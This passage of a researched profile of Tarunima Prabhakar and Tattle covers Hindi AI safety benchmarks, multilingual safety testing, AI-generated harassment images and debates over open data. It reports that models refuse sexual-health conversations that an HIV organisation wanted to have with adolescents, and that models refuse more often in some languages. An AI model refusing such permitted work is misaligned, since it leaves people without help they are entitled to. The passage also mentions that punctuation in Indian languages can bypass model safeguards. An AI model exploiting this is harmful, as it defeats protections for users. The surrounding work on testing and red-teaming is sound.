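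MLCommons included the prompts in its version 1.0 Hindi benchmark. It also promised to compare them with the Hindi prompts from its main suppliers, but still describes that analysis as "forthcoming" in its account of the project. Tattle had seen a sample from another supplier and found the hate prompts stilted and full of American prejudices, which is a good reason to expect its own to be more realistic. Only the comparison could show whether they also expose more unsafe answers. Tattle's *Building a Safety Benchmark Dataset in Hindi* lists the project as concluded. The project also produced a survey of how well language models handle Indian languages, which Tattle published in January 2025.

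### Safety across Indian languages in 2026

Hindi is one of the better-served Indian languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages. They wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and politics, had native speakers translate them, and used GPT-4o to label each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The models gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Overall, 18.7% of answers were unsafe, ranging from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5.

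In their most striking result, a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is strict because a single differing label counts as a failure. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. The models are therefore less erratic than they first appear, though a user who gets a refusal in Hindi may still get an answer in Odia. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately well with those of human reviewers, and developers have since replaced most of the models with stronger ones.

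*IndicSafe* translated the same prompts into different languages, while Tattle's project used prompts written by Hindi speakers. Translation allows a fair comparison between languages but may miss harms that nobody would think of in English. Tattle's approach can catch those harms but doesn't allow a comparison with Odia. Odia probably needs prompts written by its own speakers more than Hindi does, but they are hard to provide, largely because of the expense that worried the Uli team.

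### "Make It Real"

Uli and the Hindi prompts dealt only with text, although the activists had said in 2021 that much of the abuse came as images and video. In November 2025, Prabhakar published *Make it Real*, a report on AI-generated images in harassment, with Siddharth Pillai and Kaustubha Kalidindi, a lawyer who manages the Uli programme at Tattle. *Make it Real* focuses on ordinary people, whose cases rarely get the attention that the press and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit give to faked videos of politicians.

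The evidence comes from cases reported to Meri Trustline, a helpline run by the RATI Foundation in Mumbai. The helpline is free and confidential, and it helps people get abusive material taken down and deals with platforms and the police on their behalf, according to Aarambh India's *Meri Trustline*. StopVAW's *India* (2025) reports that about 10% of the helpline's cases now involve AI-manipulated images, and that some women have responded to the threat by leaving social media or replacing their profile photographs with drawings.

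According to Tattle's summary of the findings, most of the manipulated images reported to the helpline now show some use of AI. Women were the targets in 72% of all cases of digital manipulation and in 92% of those involving AI. In most cases of AI-generated sexual content, the perpetrator and the target had no earlier connection. Strangers usually don't have private photographs of the target, as a former partner might, but AI lets them make sexual images from a public picture.

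Getting the images removed was often hard, particularly on platforms such as X where reporting anything is difficult. Copyright complaints under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act often worked better than complaints about gender-based abuse. This tactic is useful but unreliable, because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman can claim her own selfie but may not be able to claim a picture a friend took at a wedding.

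The report finds that existing Indian law can deal with AI-generated abuse and that the problem is getting police and courts to apply it. StopVAW's summary instead places deepfakes in a legal "grey zone". The two views call for different remedies. Training police officers would address the problem the report identifies, but a new law might still leave them unsure what to do.

Helpline records cover only people who seek help, and according to the report, shame and fear keep many others silent. Its percentages therefore cannot show how common this abuse is in India. Men may also be less likely than women to call. Tattle's summary doesn't give the number of cases, and 92% of 25 cases would be much weaker evidence than 92% of 500. The finding about strangers needs particular care because callers may not know who is behind an anonymous account, so some apparent strangers could be acquaintances.

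Tattle and the news outlet Decode also spent three months tracing the apps, bots, payment networks and hosting platforms behind AI "undressing" tools. The Pulitzer Center published the investigation.

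## What has Prabhakar argued in public, and how has the work been recognised?

Prabhakar commented publicly on faked video more than five years before *Make it Real*. In February 2020, the day before an election to Delhi's legislative assembly, Manoj Tiwari of India's ruling party released two videos criticising his opponent. He appeared to speak English in one and a dialect of Hindi in the other. After the clips went viral on WhatsApp, a reporter for Vice found that they were deepfakes and that Tiwari spoke neither language. The American broadcaster NPR interviewed Prabhakar about them later that month, and the transcript is in WLRN's *Troll Watch*.

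### Political deepfakes

The party and its marketing company presented the videos as positive campaigning, but Prabhakar said a party that only wanted to reach more people could have dubbed the video or added subtitles. Delhi has many languages, and a candidate who speaks a voter's own language is telling that voter "I'm one of you". The deepfakes let Tiwari send this message without knowing the language. When the presenter suggested that this was lying, Prabhakar agreed that it was, "in a small way".

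One could reply that candidates have always courted voters with a few memorised phrases, and that dialect speakers benefit from hearing the message in their own dialect. A label saying that software produced the voice would keep that benefit and remove the false claim. India has since moved towards labelling. Tattle commented in December 2025 on a draft rule requiring labels on artificially generated content, and stricter rules on synthetic media took effect in February 2026, according to Indicator's *Briefing new deepfake rules go into effect in India* (2026).

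Prabhakar said that nobody can take such a video down once it is circulating on an encrypted chat app, so resilience there has to come from news literacy. Recipients then have to judge the clip for themselves, which is difficult. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline can help, but only people who already suspect a clip will send it in.

Some of her practical advice is out of date. She suggested watching how the eyes blink, and said the lips in the Tiwari videos moved oddly. Video generators have become much better at both since 2020, so natural blinking is no longer a sign that a video is real, though odd lip movements may still reveal a crude fake. Even the Deepfakes Analysis Unit can't label every clip with confidence. Her other advice still holds. She said it matters less to know that a video is a deepfake than to know that the candidate doesn't speak the language, and a voter can check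 which languages a candidate speaks without studying the video.

### Abuse and neglected languages

Prabhakar discussed Uli in two interviews, dated May and June 2023 on Tattle's timeline. She told the Mozilla Foundation that prolonged abuse leads people to tire and withdraw, and that "where their voices are most needed is where they actually become least vocal". She told DW Akademie, Deutsche Welle's media development arm, that Uli was an attempt to "de-normalize everyday violence experienced online".

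There is firmer evidence that women face abuse online than that the abuse silences them. Amnesty International found that 13.8% of tweets sent to 95 women politicians during India's 2019 general election were abusive, as DW Akademie reports. That figure doesn't measure how many women posted less as a result. The accounts of women withdrawing come mainly from activists, women who have faced abuse and the people who help them.

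Prabhakar also told Mozilla that more than 50 million people in India use social media in regional languages, for which basic safety tools are missing or inadequate. A video editor at the fact-checking organisation Boom told DW Akademie that she had found Hindi comments under women's selfies such as "Hey sweety, did you wake up already?" She read this as a stranger trying to learn when a woman got up and whether she was at home, but her reports to Twitter had no result. The comment contains no slur, and a moderator who reads it in translation could easily mistake it for friendliness.

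Prabhakar proposes building moderation tools around what people of marginalised genders perceive and report as harassment. A platform that adopted this approach would have to guard against organised groups who report their opponents to silence them. Uli avoids this problem because it changes only what its own user sees. At the time of the interview, it had been downloaded only 80 times since July 2022, according to DW Akademie. One activist at Point of View, a Mumbai non-profit, said it had missed some offensive comments in a trial, while a colleague had used it happily for four months.

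### Young users and default safeguards

In November 2025 Prabhakar joined a panel at *Access, Agency, Azaadi: The Internet We Deserve*, an event in Mumbai. According to Tattle's summary, she said that the pursuit of profit often keeps platforms from doing the right thing for young users. She also said that young people need spaces where they can gain confidence with technology by making mistakes and learning from them. Her argument works best for spaces where a mistake has limited consequences, because some mistakes online, such as sending an intimate photograph to a stranger, are permanent.

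She described a harder case on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, on a panel that Tattle hosted with Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026), an organisation serving people affected by HIV wanted its chatbot to discuss sexual health with adolescents, but many of the underlying models treat such conversations as unsafe. The HIV organisation thought a chatbot that refused would be no better than the parents and society who already avoided the subject. Other non-profits that work with adolescents wanted no sexual conversation at all. Prabhakar asked organisations to document such cases publicly so that they could work out answers together, rather than proposing a rule herself.

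### Testing AI in the social sector

Prabhakar said on the same panel that chatbots have become fairly easy to build, but that there is less investment in testing whether they work for their purpose. Many non-profits have no software engineers to do this testing. She argued that six organisations building the same tools separately would waste scarce money, and that they should share open ones. She said the tools should also suit people without technical training, such as the staff of a nutrition programme.

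An audience member asked how governments could set standard benchmarks. Prabhakar answered that nobody can measure everything, and that priorities depend on the use. Gender bias is always a problem, but it is especially dangerous in a maternal health chatbot that people may ask about the sex of a foetus. However, if every organisation designs its own test, a government cannot easily compare products. Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence suggested an approach that would help, in which experts first try to make a system fail (red teaming) and then build a benchmark for the weaknesses they find.

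Prabhakar would automate some of the testing. She said people have to discover a new kind of risk, but software can then produce many variations of it. She gave the example of punctuation in Indian languages, which can bypass a model's safeguards. Once testers know this, they can try one symbol after another until the developers fix the fault, and then somebody finds another fault. She doubted that this process would ever produce a perfectly safe system.

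Many developers now use one language model to judge another's answers. Prabhakar wanted people to check a sample as well, even if it was only 0.5%, because the judge is weak in the same languages as the model it is judging. For a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers, that would mean checking 50. If the judge is wrong about 10% of answers, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of its mistakes, but if it is wrong about 1%, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include none. The check would therefore reveal a judge that is bad at Hindi but could easily miss a rare, serious error in medical advice.

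Tattle's staff disagree about how far to rely on AI. *Drafting Tattle's AI Policy* (Tattle, 2026) describes a team poll in January 2026 in which every option, from not using AI at all to trying as many tools as possible, got at least one vote. The nine members then wrote a policy together. Some of them opposed uses such as labelling and analysing qualitative data, which is close to Prabhakar's position on human judgement. Experts may be right that their work needs a human, but they are not neutral judges of that. In the discussion, people were most protective of their own expertise and more willing to see AI do other people's jobs.

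### How open should data be?

Prabhakar has changed her position most on open data. Tattle released the first version of Uli's data and model openly. By October 2023, when Prabhakar and Manohar gave the webinar *Data Cooperatives and Open Source AI*, the team was considering limits on the data. Part of the reason was that Uli made up for platforms' neglect of languages other than English, so giving the data away could in effect subsidise the companies responsible.

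In *Data Transparency in Open Source AI* (2024), Prabhakar gave two more reasons: labelling abuse is exhausting expert work that deserves fair pay, and abusive users who can read a list of flagged words can change their language to avoid it. Yet in April that year she had told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that Uli's open list, which by then had more than 600 entries in four languages, was "critical for ongoing work in AI safety". Both statements are reasonable, since the same list can help both moderators and the abusive users they are trying to catch.

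As a compromise, she proposed a staggered release, with older data open to all and the newest available on request. If Tattle waited two years before opening each batch, someone reading the public list could avoid the older slurs but would not see which newly coined ones Uli had caught. A platform that wanted the recent data would have to ask, and Tattle could then require it to pay or credit the annotators. The delay would make little difference for caste slurs that everybody already knows. Outside researchers also could not fully check a model trained on the latest data until the two years were up.

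Tattle's choice also affected whether it could call its model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must disclose the complete training code and enough information about the data for others to recreate the system, according to Tech Policy Press' *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*. They don't have to publish the data itself.

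Prabhakar wrote in *On the OSAID Definition* (2024) that this made her uncomfortable, because "I don't trust research that doesn't publish its data". She still accepted the definition for the time being. Some data, such as records of people's reproductive health or spending, can't be public, and a stricter rule would exclude whole areas of AI. An imperfect definition would at least let people test a company's claim to be open source. She thought even its failure could be useful if it led to a better definition or persuaded people to stop using the label for AI.

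Harish Pillay disagrees about the data, and in *Open Data For Accountability*, a talk at the FOSSAsia Summit in Bangkok, Pillay (2025) proposed renaming the current definition a "Lesser" one and writing a second version that requires full publication of training data. This would address much of Prabhakar's own unease, because a model trained on private health records could still carry the lesser label, and users would know that they could not inspect all of its training data.

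At IndiaFOSS, an open-source software conference, in September 2025, Prabhakar argued for an alternative to fully open or fully closed data. In the abstract for her talk, *Rethinking Data Contracts for Open Source AI*, she writes that openness lets others examine and reproduce a model but poses risks to privacy and abuse detection. She adds that large language models may undermine the projects that produce open knowledge, because the corporations that build the models have far more power than the people who create the datasets.

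She proposes developing new "data contracts" that keep as much openness as possible while dealing with recognition, privacy and misuse. The staggered release is one form this could take. Under an ordinary open licence, anybody may copy the data and pass it on. A contract could instead let a university study the data for free, charge a company for using it and forbid both to republish the newest slurs. Enforcement would be difficult, because Tattle would need to notice that a company had trained a model on its data without permission and then afford a dispute. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so it would offer little protection after a leak.

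The broader argument over open AI is mostly about finished models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as weighing wider access and innovation against the risk that malicious users will remove a model's safeguards. Prabhakar shares the worry about misuse but also asks who gets paid and credited for the data.

### Positions, talks and advisory roles

Prabhakar's fellowship at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is with its Centre for Responsible AI, according to her staff profile. She already held it in 2024, when OpenForum Europe included it in her speaker biography. Tattle's timeline also records these talks and roles:

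- **November 2024:** a panel on the digital gender divide, at a side event of the Asia-Pacific ministerial conference on the Beijing+30 review of women's rights.
- **April 2025:** a presentation on fact-checkers' access to data, at a symposium on encryption and disinformation organised by LMU Munich.
- **July 2025:** a place on the review committee for OpenForum Europe's academic symposium.
- **October 2025:** a talk on testing language models for accuracy and inclusion, for the Natural Language Processing Community of Practice.
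- **November 2025:** opening remarks at a Delhi roundtable on putting AI safety into practice, and a lecture on data and open-source AI at the Takshashila Institution.
- **December 2025:** membership of a working group on evaluating AI in the social sector, run by the Agency Fund and C4GD.

Colleagues also represent Tattle. One of them, Baarish, spoke at the summit on 16 February 2026 in a session about why non-profits should evaluate their AI, according to Tattle's *Discussions on AI Evals and Social Sector* (2026). Kalidindi and another colleague, Saurav, joined the advisory group for a United Nations Population Fund symposium on technology and gender-based violence in 2025.

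Tattle also helped bring MisinfoCon to India. The conference series on misinformation started at the MIT Media Lab in 2017, and Tattle organised the first Indian edition with the non-profit Meedan and the journalism network Hacks/Hackers. Tattle's *Misinfocon India* (2023) gives the dates as 12 to 14 May 2023, in Bangalore. Technologists, journalists, designers and policy specialists spent two days on short talks and workshops, followed by a day-long hackathon. Tattle ran a second, two-day edition in the same city in March 2025.

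### Awards and certification

Tattle's timeline lists no award to Prabhakar alone. She has written that she worked on "award-winning" development projects before Tattle, but did not name them. The main recognition since then belongs to groups:

| Recognition | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Digital public good status for Feluda | September 2023 | Tattle |
| Outstanding Paper Award, Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms | June 2024 | Authors of the Uli dataset paper |
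| Most innovative collaboration, Global Fact 2024 | June 2024 | Deepfakes Analysis Unit |
| Digital public good status for Uli | August 2024 | Tattle |

Prabhakar shares the paper award with her co-authors, who include fifteen of the annotators. Tattle says the award recognised the paper's approach to annotation, so the annotators have a particularly strong claim to it. Tattle shares the Global Fact award with the other partners behind the unit. It has also received smaller honours of its own. The Indian organisation Agami shortlisted it for a prize in 2022, and in May 2023 Feluda was one of nine open-source projects featured at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington.

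Uli's status as a digital public good is a certification rather than a prize. Reviewers for the Digital Public Goods Alliance check licensing, documentation and privacy, among other things. The certification shows that Uli meets the standard for an open project, but doesn't show that it reduces abuse.

Tattle dates Uli's certification to June 2024, while the Alliance's registry gives 29 August. The registry is more reliable because its log records each step, starting with George's application on 1 August. The log also lists Uli as a "nominee" until the day it passed, so Tattle may have been counting from an earlier nomination.

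The Alliance has since begun reviewing Uli again. In January 2026 a first-level reviewer passed it on every criterion except platform independence, which concerns reliance on closed technology. Uli stores data with Amazon, although the registry notes that open alternatives exist. In 2024 a first-level reviewer also failed it on this criterion, but a senior reviewer passed it after consulting an expert. The registry shows no final decision on the renewal and still lists Uli as a digital public good. Open licensing is also a criterion, so a decision to withhold the newest slurs could make a later review harder.
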